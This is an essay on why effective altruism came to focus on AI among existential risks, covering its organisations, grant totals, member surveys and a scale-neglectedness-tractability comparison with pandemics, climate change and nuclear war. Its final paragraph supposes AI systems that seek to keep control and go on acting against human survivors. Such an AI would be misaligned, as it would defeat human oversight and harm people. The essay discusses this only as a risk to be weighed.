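# Why effective altruism came to focus on AI among existential risks

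## What is effective altruism, and what would explain its choice of AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape in the late 2000s, mainly in Britain and the United States, and first drew attention for its work on global poverty, especially its donations to charities that hand out mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Some members work instead on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. They have concentrated on artificial intelligence (AI) more than on pandemics, nuclear war or climate change.

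The name dates from 3 December 2011, when seventeen people founding an organisation in Oxford voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, describes EA in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) as both working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources and acting on the answer. As a working assumption, he takes "the good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. His definition doesn't specify which causes are good or how much anyone ought to give.

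Cause neutrality follows from this. It means choosing which problem to work on by the good one expects to do, with no prior attachment to any problem. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives the example of someone who values all people equally and finds that dementia research is not the most effective way to help them. That person should not fund it, even if a relative had the disease. A cause-neutral movement could work on a single problem if an impartial comparison led it there, as the philosopher Stefan Schubert points out in *Understanding cause neutrality*, though people often use the term to mean supporting a spread of causes.

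EA makes such comparisons using three criteria: importance, neglectedness and tractability. Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's largest funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), defines importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness as how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and tractability as how much further progress new money could achieve. Its example is lead poisoning, which contributes to around a million deaths a year, yet philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it. The problem also looked solvable. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food safety authority acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 percent.

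Few existential risks allow that kind of measurement. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants is less useful for goals such as reducing the chance of a bioterrorism catastrophe, and that its staff then rely more on qualitative comparison. AI poses the same difficulty. Where less can be measured, the judgement of whoever is choosing matters more, and that person's training, friends and funders can all influence it.

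### Existential risk and longtermism

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or permanently destroy most of its potential. The permanent collapse of civilisation would therefore count, even if some people survived. The wider term "global catastrophic risk" covers any risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) calls risks "endurable" if humanity could recover and "terminal" if it could not. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but probably an endurable one.

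To explain why terminal risks deserve so much weight, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99 percent war is the larger one. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because only the outcome in which everyone dies also prevents every later generation from existing. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or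 not the person would have existed anyway. Many people reject at least one of these assumptions.

Someone who accepts all of this argument still has no reason to choose AI over other existential risks, because the same 10¹⁶ lives are at stake in an engineered pandemic. Bostrom listed advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as likely sources of existential risk, and he granted that much of the total might lie in "rather speculative scenarios" to which nobody could assign precise probabilities.

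Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill (2019) recounts in *'Longtermism'* that he proposed the word in October 2017 to replace clumsy phrases such as "people interested in x-risk reduction". He also distinguishes longtermism from concern about existential risk. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century can want to prevent it for the sake of people now alive, and a longtermist can work on political institutions or economic growth instead of survival.

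AI risk here means existential risk from people losing control of advanced AI systems or misusing them. AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to reduce this risk.

### The organisations

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do and recommends the best. Two years later MacAskill and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. An explainer from the news agency AFP, which Hong Kong's The Standard ran in autumn 2026, traces the movement's organised beginnings to these two groups. 80,000 Hours, named after the rough length of a working life, advises people on careers that do good. The Centre for Effective Altruism began as the umbrella body for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and now focuses on building the EA community.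 Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and mainly spends the couple's fortune.

Other groups had been thinking about the far future of technology for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 (EA Forum, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*), and it does mathematical and computer science research meant to make advanced AI safer. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study the largest dangers and possibilities facing humanity. The university's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the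 institute closed on 16 April 2024 (404 Media, *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*). LessWrong is the online forum of the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and is concerned with good reasoning and AI risk.

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute are both older than GiveWell. EA could have inherited its interest in AI from them, though the founding dates alone don't show whether it did.

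### The puzzle

MacAskill credits the EA community with using bednets to protect 6.5 million children from malaria in 2016 alone. In the same sentence, he credits it with helping to make technical AI safety a mainstream area of machine learning research. The pairing looks odd to an outsider because researchers can test bednets in randomised trials but can't run a trial on human extinction, and the AI systems that worried people in EA did not exist in 2016.

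Also in 2016, 80,000 Hours first ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem. But in a 2017 survey of effective altruists that MacAskill reports, which anyone could answer, 41 percent named extreme poverty as their top cause and 16 percent named AI. In April 2025, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that 80,000 Hours would put its proactive effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and would do little or no research on careers in unrelated fields.

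EA still supports work on global poverty. Coefficient Giving remains a major backer of GiveWell, and the philosopher Richard Chappell, an EA proponent, told AFP that the movement's three big causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. The puzzle is why, within the last of these, people who professed to have no favourite cause put AI, a speculative technology, first among the dangers facing humanity.

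### Justification, stated reasons and causes

People debating this choice often conflate three questions: whether AI deserves top priority, what reasons people in EA give for prioritizing it, and what caused them to prioritize it.

Whether AI deserves first place among existential risks depends on how probable a catastrophe from each risk is, how much money and labour already go into preventing it, and whether more would help. The answers don't depend on how anyone in EA came to care about these questions.

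Explaining their focus on AI in 2025, 80,000 Hours' staff wrote that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, that fairly little work had gone into reducing the risks, and that there was still time to influence the technology before laws and norms settled around it. They thought this focus was right "even through our cause-impartial lens".

Causes are harder to establish. Calling something a cause of the focus on AI means claiming that without it the focus would have been weaker, come later, or not come at all. People's stated reasons are evidence of this, but limited evidence. 80,000 Hours' staff reported that they expected AGI much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. That change of mind may well explain why they dropped other work in 2025, but it cannot explain a ranking they had already made in 2016.

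A belief with a social cause can still be true. Most people think that the Earth goes round the Sun because a teacher told them so, and it does. Philosophers use the name "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of where people got it. The politics around EA invites that mistake. Many in the Trump administration, by AFP's account, think that the movement fuels unfounded and exaggerated fears about AI. Suppose someone proved that friendships and grants had spread every one of those fears. Whether they were unfounded would remain an open question. (People who dismiss AI risk have teachers, colleagues and employers too.)

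The origin of a belief affects how much weight other people should give it. If a view would have spread through a group whether it was true or false, the number of people who hold it is no evidence in its favour. A thousand people who took the view from the same five authors add very little to what the five knew, so people outside the group have to judge the arguments directly.

A good argument for a choice may not be the reason people made it. Suppose a donor supports dementia research because her father had the disease. Years later she reads a careful argument that the field is neglected and promising. The argument may be right, and she may quote it sincerely, but she would have kept giving without it. Something similar could be true of longtermism. In one common version of the case for AI, longtermism is a premise and the priority of AI is the conclusion, but the movement may not have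 reached them in that order. 80,000 Hours put AI first in 2016, a year before MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism". The view is older than its name, as Bostrom's calculation shows, so these dates don't show that the argument was an afterthought, but they are a reason to check the history rather than infer it from the argument.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several causes may have worked at different stages. A few people could have reached the view by argument, and a donor could then have paid them to work on it. Evidence that grants enlarged the field would therefore not refute the claim that argument started it. Newcomers might have taken up the view by deference, trusting people who held it without checking the argument themselves. There might also have been a selection effect, in which the group's views shift because people worried about AI join and people bored by it leave,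 even if nobody changes their mind.

An explanation also has to show why EA chose AI over other existential risks. Concern for future generations explains an interest in existential risk, but it would explain a focus on pandemics equally well.

The most useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different things. Suppose that superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, published much lower estimates of the danger from AI, or that governments began to spend heavily on AI safety. If effective altruists chose AI because of arguments about expected good, some of their effort should shift elsewhere, unless another estimate had meanwhile changed in AI's favour. If they mainly inherited the focus from the rationalist community and from transhumanism (the movement that favours changing the human condition through technology, including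 enhancement and machine superintelligence), there is less reason to expect a shift.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Argument: members compared the risks and AI came out ahead | The comparison comes before the conclusion, and effort moves when estimates or neglectedness change |
| Lineage: EA took the view over from transhumanists and rationalists | The founders, or the people they learned from, held the view before any comparison of causes |
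| Money: a few donors and grant-makers set the direction | Organisations and members turn to AI after the grants, and follow the funders when the funders change course |
| Talent: the problem suited the people EA had attracted | Programmers, mathematicians and philosophers favour AI more than members with other training do |
| Deference and status: members adopted the view of those they admired | Many hold the view firmly but have no estimate of their own, and newcomers move towards it as they spend time with the group |
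| Industry interests: AI companies gained from the concern | Support from companies comes before the growth in concern, and the concern takes forms that suit them |
| Later events: advances in AI made the danger plain | Most of the concentration comes after 2022, and people with no ties to EA become worried at the same time |

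## How far has effective altruism concentrated on AI?

People outside effective altruism often take it to be mainly about AI. The Economist wrote in *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial carried by the Hindustan Times in autumn 2026, that many adherents see stopping AI from wiping out humanity as the urgent ethical requirement for anyone who wants to do good. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that November in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis right now, but "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He added that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years.

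Grant records can more or less settle how far effective altruism's funding has concentrated on AI. Its emphasis is vaguer, though the work people choose and surveys of members give some idea of it.

### Grants up to 2022

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that very few philanthropists were then thinking seriously about the risks. The field was so small that most of the money went to training programmes and early-stage research centres.

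From 2015 to 2021, Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI risk grew by about as much each year as its spending on some other programmes. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals of the 107 grants that the funder had filed under AI risk. The line rose by about $9 million a year, though the fit was loose because the totals varied so much. *Linear regressions of the annual amount granted by Open Philanthropy* reports that farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform each grew by about $8 million a year over the same period.

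The fullest estimate of how the whole movement divided its money in those years is for 2019, when donors gave about $416 million. Todd (2021), in *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, put global health at 44 percent, farm animal welfare at 13 percent and near-term US policy at 8 percent. AI and biosecurity (preventing natural and engineered pandemics) each received about 10 percent, and all other global catastrophic risks together received about 3 percent. AI therefore got less than half of the money for catastrophic risks, three years after 80,000 Hours had ranked it first. Todd made these estimates in early 2020 and, on the 80,000 Hours website, asks readers to treat them as "extremely rough", but they would have to be badly wrong for AI to have had a large lead.

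Open Philanthropy then raised its support for GiveWell's recommended global health programmes from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021, according to *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*, and tentatively planned to give much more over the next two years. Those plans fell through, partly because of the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA. Open Philanthropy still recommended over $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, more than in any previous year, according to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger 2023).

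*Historical EA funding data* counts $2.6 billion in publicly recorded grants from 2012 to 2022, about 63 percent of it for global health. EA was still focused mostly on disease and poverty in 2022, judging by this funding.

### AI against the other existential risks

The even split between AI and biosecurity didn't last. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for AI and $30 million for biosecurity in 2024, and $351 million and $65 million in 2025. AI received roughly 85 percent of the combined sum in both years. For 2026, Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI. When it published these figures, it had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity that year, about as much as a single $160 million AI grant to Resolution, a new research organisation.

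The AI total covers technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping organisations start). Todd counted support for the EA movement separately, so some of the change since 2019 may come from differences in how spending was categorised. AI's lead is smaller, but still there, when only technical safety is counted. By Coefficient Giving's count, technical AI safety received $46 million in 2024, one and a half times the biosecurity total, and $157 million in 2025, more than twice the biosecurity total.

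Biosecurity grants have roughly kept pace with AI grants since 2024, so AI must have pulled ahead before then. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* offers some support for this. When a reader asked whether AI had crowded out other work within the category for long-term and existential risks, Jacco broke down Open Philanthropy's grants and found more money for AI than in the previous five years or so, and about the same for the other areas. This suggests that AI gained its lead through new money, without cuts to work on other risks.

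Another reader found this hard to reconcile with the shrinking of well-known research groups. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter, had become much smaller, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had also shrunk. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Jacco's breakdown left out smaller funders. Particular groups can also lose funding while the total stays steady, especially if most of the money goes to work on pandemics.

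One of those smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives an even larger share of its money to AI. The fund mainly distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and it allocated about $34 million in 2025. JuanGarcia (2025) calculated in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* that 86 percent went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity.

None of these tallies lists nuclear war separately. Todd's estimates include it in the 3 percent for other catastrophic risks. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it would be part of the remaining 7 percent or so, which also funds work on fertility, longevity and forecasting. Whatever the exact amount, it is small compared with funding for AI.

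AI funding has recently grown far more than people had projected from the early grants. Grilo extended the 2015–2021 trend to get $105 million for AI in 2025, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected about $70 million. Technical safety research alone received more than either amount.

### AI's share of all EA money

The same AI grants are much less dominant within EA funding as a whole. Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 was over $1 billion, according to Berger's letter, so about a third went to AI. The funder's largest grant of 2024 went towards clean drinking water, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*.

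Including other donors further enlarges the total against which AI's share is measured. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* roughly estimates how money was divided across all the organisations that raise or direct funds for effective charities, a somewhat larger group than EA's own funders. About half went to global health, 30 percent to global catastrophic risks, 10 percent to animal welfare and 5 percent to climate change. The share for catastrophic risks was up from about 20 percent in 2024. If AI received 85 percent of the catastrophic-risk money, as it did at Coefficient Giving, its share of the total would be about a quarter.

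In 2025, AI accounted for most spending on existential risk, about a third of the largest funder's budget, and perhaps a quarter of all effective giving.

GiveWell's grants are the simplest measure of funding for global health. GiveWell says it directed $397 million in 2024, and its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $418 million. In July 2026, it expected that year's total to approach or exceed $1 billion. The table compares these figures with Coefficient Giving's for AI and biosecurity. The 2019 row shows the shares Todd gives for the whole movement.

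| Year | AI | Biosecurity | Global health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 10% of EA funding | about 10% | about 44% |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | $397 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | $418 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million so far | about $1 billion expected |

The comparison leaves out money on both sides. GiveWell doesn't direct all the money that effective altruists give to global health, and Coefficient Giving isn't the only funder of AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven AI safety funders, and Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70 percent of their grants in 2025. The bulletin's best guesses for 2026 add up to roughly $1.8 billion, with some double counting. Part of that would not ordinarily be considered EA money, since the list includes the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company behind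 ChatGPT.

Robinson was therefore right about the past. Global health received more than AI in every year for which there are figures up to 2025, and several times as much over the whole period. His claim that it received "much more" fits 2024 better than 2025, when AI funding had nearly caught up with GiveWell's, and probably doesn't fit 2026.

Global health might have fallen clearly behind AI in 2026 if Coefficient Giving had not increased its support. In December 2025 it had committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for the coming year, and it later raised this to $1 billion. It describes the increase as a one-off surge, made because it expects other donors to bring much more money to this kind of work. If they don't, AI could become EA's largest cause in funding as well as emphasis.

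### What members prioritise

The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is the best record of what ordinary members think. Respondents use a five-point scale, from "not any resources" to "top priority", to rate how much of EA's resources each cause should get. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) reports about 1,850 responses. Participation is voluntary, so the results may not represent the whole movement.

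Respondents rated AI risks and global health highest, with about 70 percent calling each a top or near-top priority. Thirty-five percent called AI a top priority, and 30 percent called global health one. Respondents rated each cause separately, so one person could name several top priorities. The 2017 survey, in which extreme poverty led AI by a wide margin, counted only each person's single top cause, so its percentages aren't comparable with these.

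Ratings from successive surveys are a more reliable guide to the trend. Global health was clearly ahead in 2015, the first EA Survey year that Pedersen and Moss include, and Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* also describes it as dominating the early surveys. According to Moss in *EA Survey 2020*, it was still the highest-rated cause that year, although its rating had been falling while those for AI and animal welfare rose. AI caught up with global health only after that, so members came to place AI at the top years after 80,000 Hours did.

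Some of this shift came from people changing their minds. In Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 cause prioritization*, 42 percent of respondents said they had switched their main cause since joining. Of those who switched, 57 percent had left global poverty and 54 percent had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Newcomers with different interests could account for the rest of the shift, but these percentages don't show how much each group contributed.

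Within existential risk, members favor AI less strongly than funders do. In 2024, 62 percent of members rated biosecurity a top or near-top priority, not far below the figure for AI, while Coefficient Giving was spending more than five times as much on AI as on biosecurity. The gap between members' ratings of the two causes is wider when only top ratings are counted, with just 15 percent calling biosecurity a top priority. Ratings also don't show directly how members would divide money, since someone could think pandemics nearly as important as AI and still believe that AI projects can make better use of the next million dollars.

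Since 2020, however, ratings of the causes have diverged. Pedersen and Moss found that ratings for nuclear security, climate change and other existential risks peaked in 2020 and then declined. Between 2022 and 2024, only AI and animal welfare rose, while biosecurity fell. Respondents were split on climate change, which 35 percent put at or near the top and 38 percent wanted to give few resources or none.

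The 2024 survey also asked people to divide EA's resources between broad groups of causes. On average, they gave about 37 percent to helping people in the near term, 35 percent to longtermist causes, which included global catastrophic risks, and 24 percent to animals. Compared with the rough estimate of 2025 funding, this split would give less to global health, a little more to catastrophic risks and more than twice as much to animals. The comparison is loose, because "resources" can include people's time, but it gives little sign that funders have prioritized catastrophic risks against members' wishes. Respondents disagreed widely, however, and their allocations to longtermist causes ranged from nothing to everything.

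### Leaders and workers

Surveys of EA's leaders are much smaller. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, 25 people who attended a meeting of the movement's organisers answered questions about funding needs, useful skills and the value of new staff. A shorter version for other EA organisations drew only seven replies. With so few respondents, inviting a few different people could change the results. Questions about hiring also don't show how leaders would divide money between causes.

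The best available hint of a gap between leaders and other members comes from the membership survey. Respondents who called themselves highly engaged in EA would give 39 percent of resources to longtermist causes, against 30 percent among the less engaged. Leaders are presumably among the most engaged, but the survey doesn't identify them, so it can't show how far their views differ from those of other committed members. Some members do feel such a gap. In a community survey that Rethink Priorities ran in the winter of 2023–24, complaints included too much emphasis on AI and existential risk.

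The choices of organisations are clearer evidence of a concentration on AI. In the years after 2016, 80,000 Hours favoured AI in its career advice much more strongly than the average member of the movement did.

People had also moved towards AI before most of the money did. Todd found that labour in 2019 was distributed differently from funding, with AI, research on priorities and the movement itself, and animal welfare all prominent. This makes sense because a young research field spends less per worker than a programme that buys malaria nets for millions of people. Grant totals alone therefore understate how much of EA's attention AI had in 2019.

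MATS, a programme that prepares people for research careers in AI safety, illustrates the growth since then. It received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019 and had five fellows in its first cohort. According to Berger in the Coefficient Giving letter, it now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants. MATS reports that over 80 percent of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. Many work at AI companies or in government, and they do not necessarily consider themselves effective altruists.

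Grant-making has become a sizeable occupation too. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about 110 full-time staff across the eleven funders, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving. These figures show that the field has grown, but they cover only AI work, so we can't use them to compare the number of people working on AI safety with the number in biosecurity or nuclear policy.

### How accurate is "settled on AI"?

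The phrase accurately describes EA's spending on existential risk, at least since 2024. It is wrong about the movement as a whole, which still spends large sums on global health and whose members rate the two causes about equally. "Settled" also suggests more agreement than exists, since nearly two-thirds of the respondents in 2024 did not call AI a top priority.

AI grants were still small when 80,000 Hours made its choice in 2016, and three years later the money for existential risks was evenly divided between AI and biosecurity. The large grants of the 2020s came too late to explain the original choice, but a full explanation of the concentration also has to cover the years after 2016, when most of the growth happened.

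## Do the movement's own criteria pick out AI?

The standard case for focusing on AI starts with existential risk in general. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that humanity loses an enormous number of future lives with every delay in settling space, but that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His 2013 calculation, which counts 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth alone, is a more modest version of the same argument. The philosopher Nick Beckstead broadened it in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He argued that our actions matter most for their expected effect on humanity's path over millions or billions of years, including both whether our descendants survive and how well they live.

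Since this supports work on pandemics equally well, the case for AI has to rest on importance, neglectedness and tractability.

### Turning the criteria into a formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three criteria so that multiplying them gives the good done by an extra dollar. It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

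- Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do.
- Solvability is the share of the remaining problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources going into it.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources.

An extra $1 million raises the budget of a $10 million field by 10 percent and that of a $10 billion field by 0.01 percent. If doubling either budget would do the same amount of good, the extra million does about a thousand times as much good in the smaller field.

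This assumes diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, offered a theoretical explanation. A research field contains many problems, some of which take thousands of times more resources to solve than others, and people tend to solve the easier ones first. One of his examples is the number of new drugs approved in the United States, which has risen roughly in a straight line while spending on drug research has grown exponentially.

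The formula for existential risks follows in a few steps. Let p be the chance that a risk causes an existential catastrophe this century, V the value of the future that the catastrophe would destroy, R current yearly spending, and t the share of the risk that doubling R would remove. Scale is then p × V. With logarithmic returns, the share of the risk removed grows as t × log₂(R), so one more dollar removes t ÷ (R × ln 2) of it. The value of that dollar is

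p × V × t ÷ (R × ln 2).

V and ln 2 are the same for every existential risk. A comparison between two of them therefore depends only on

p × t ÷ R,

which is probability times tractability, divided by current spending.

The expected number of future lives does not affect this ranking. Someone who expects 10¹⁶ lives will rank AI and pandemics in the same order as someone who expects 10¹², provided they agree on the other inputs.

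### Working the sum

People in EA often turn to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) for estimates of how likely each risk is. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord* tabulates these figures, and 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* gives his total for all risks as 1 in 6. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. Even the orders of magnitude are disputed, but if Ord was about right, AI is far more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than nuclear war or climate change.

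80,000 Hours first ranked AI at the top in 2016, before anyone had Ord's figures. Combining those figures with 2016 spending therefore reconstructs a comparison that people at the time could only have made with other estimates.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and again to $6.6 million in 2016. By then, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. The total includes safety researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, counted very roughly at $300,000 each.

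Biosecurity was already much larger. GiveWell found that the US federal government alone spent nearly $6 billion on it in 2012, though most of that money was for ordinary outbreaks and attacks, which would not threaten humanity's future. In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, discounted work with little bearing on the worst catastrophes and guessed that useful spending came to about $1 billion a year. His figure is probably close enough for 2016.

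Effective Altruism New Zealand's figure for climate change is "hundreds of billions per year". The calculation below uses $200 billion, the smallest amount that fits that phrase.

AI safety spending has since grown a great deal. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $111.2 million for 2024, which is less than Coefficient Giving's own total for AI that year and so probably reflects a narrower definition. The best guesses in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to roughly $1.8 billion for 2026. That total covers only philanthropic money and leaves out the companies' own safety teams, which AI Impacts had included, so the real growth since 2016 is even larger. On biosecurity, 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts US biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026.

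In the table, AI's lead is how many times more good an extra dollar does on AI than on the other risk, assuming both are equally tractable.

| Rival risk | Ord's estimate | Spending around 2016 | AI's lead in 2016 | Latest spending | AI's lead in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics, counting only the most relevant work | 1 in 30 | $1 billion | 460 times | $1 billion | 1.7 times |
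| Engineered pandemics, counting all US federal spending | 1 in 30 | $6 billion | 2,700 times | $27 billion | 45 times |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | $200 billion | 3 million times | $200 billion | 11,000 times |

For nuclear war, it is easier to work backwards and calculate how little the world would have to spend on prevention for an extra dollar to do as much good there as on AI. In 2016 that threshold was about $66,000 a year, and governments and foundations spent more than that. By 2026 it had risen to $18 million, which is still tiny compared with what governments spend on arms control and securing nuclear material, but is roughly what a modest philanthropic field spends.

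### Which input does the work?

In 2016, AI stood out mostly because it was neglected. Ord estimates that AI is three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe, while useful biosecurity work received about 150 times as much money as work on AI risk. Together, these differences give AI a 460-fold lead in risk per dollar spent. By the same estimates, AI is 100 times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, and work on climate change received 30,000 times as much money.

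Work on AI risk was so neglected in 2016 that the case for funding it depended little on exactly how likely a catastrophe was. With everything else held the same, it would have tied with engineered pandemics for the next dollar even if the chance of an AI catastrophe had been about 1 in 4,600. Someone who thought Ord's figure for AI was hundreds of times too high could still have given that dollar to AI.

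The same isn't true ten years later. AI safety spending has grown about 270-fold, so with logarithmic returns an extra dollar does about 1/270 as much good as before. 80,000 Hours' scoring system adds two points for every factor of ten, and the organisation's staff are reasonably confident that one problem is better than another when the gap is at least four points. The growth in spending has lowered AI's score by nearly five points. On Lewis's adjusted figure for biosecurity, AI now needs a probability of at least 6 percent to stay ahead. If all US biodefence money is counted instead, 0.2 percent would be enough. Someone who thinks 1 in 10 is the right order of magnitude can therefore still prefer AI, but the case now depends heavily on that probability.

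Logarithmic returns may exaggerate the decline. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than this early in a field's life, and he cites research on scientists' careers in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of a mature field's size but with the square root of a young one's. If progress on AI safety had followed a square root throughout, the value of an extra dollar would have fallen about 17-fold since 2016, and AI would still be more than twenty times ahead of pandemics on Lewis's figure. (A field that spends $1.8 billion a year is probably no longer at such an early stage.)

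For a donor in 2016 who expected AI safety to attract large sums soon, current spending overstated how neglected the field was. 80,000 Hours recognises this problem but has no general solution. But Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that the prospect of later money is a reason, other things being equal, to work earlier and favour risks that might come soon, because a risk that arrives early will have received little work by then. This argument strengthens the case for AI if advanced systems could plausibly arrive within a couple of decades, and does so less if they are a century away.

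### What the spending figures leave out

The AI figure is defined more narrowly than the biosecurity figure, which makes AI look more neglected than it would in a like-for-like comparison. AI Impacts included only organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It left out computer scientists who worked on verifying or explaining software for other reasons, although some of their work might help. GiveWell's $6 billion figure covers every kind of federal biosecurity work.

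80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that someone with a motive could make a problem look more pressing by redrawing its borders. It suggests counting only deliberate effort, then lowering the solvability score if many people are making progress on the problem for other reasons. This works only if scorers also make that adjustment for AI, where companies have their own reasons to want systems that follow instructions.

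The biosecurity totals are unreliable even for a single country and year. Lewis put planned US spending for 2019 at around $3 billion, while the newer 80,000 Hours profile gives $17 billion for the same year. A reader of *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* thought the post had treated a five-year budget request of $88.2 billion as a yearly one. The reader estimated that the United States accounts for about 25 percent of the world's government spending on biosecurity, not the 90 percent given in the post.

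If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally tractable, a sole funder does the most good by dividing its money in proportion to the probabilities of the two risks. On Ord's estimates, that means spending $3 on AI for every $1 on engineered pandemics. In 2025 Coefficient Giving spent $5.40 on AI for every $1 on biosecurity. If nobody else had been funding either problem, an extra dollar would therefore have done 1.8 times as much good on biosecurity as on AI.

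Other people do spend money on pandemics, and the formula is supposed to include it. With Lewis's $1 billion already going to pandemics, AI spending could rise to $3 billion a year before an extra dollar would do as much good on pandemics as on AI. So Ord's estimates can justify Coefficient Giving's heavier spending on AI, but only if a good deal of government biosecurity work counts as a substitute for the funder's own. If most of that work would do nothing against a pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible, Coefficient Giving is spending too little on biosecurity by its own criteria.

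### Does AI differ in kind?

Many people who prioritise AI would say that all this treats it too much like the other risks, because a disaster caused by AI might leave nobody to rebuild. By contrast, Lewis notes that a plague that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave about 78 million people, more than are thought to have lived at any time in prehistory, with much of today's knowledge and technology. He therefore expects most global biological catastrophes to fall short of existential ones, and thinks this counts against work on pandemics for anyone who is confident that humanity would recover. AI systems with the goal of keeping control could deliberately go on acting against the survivors, which a virus can't do.

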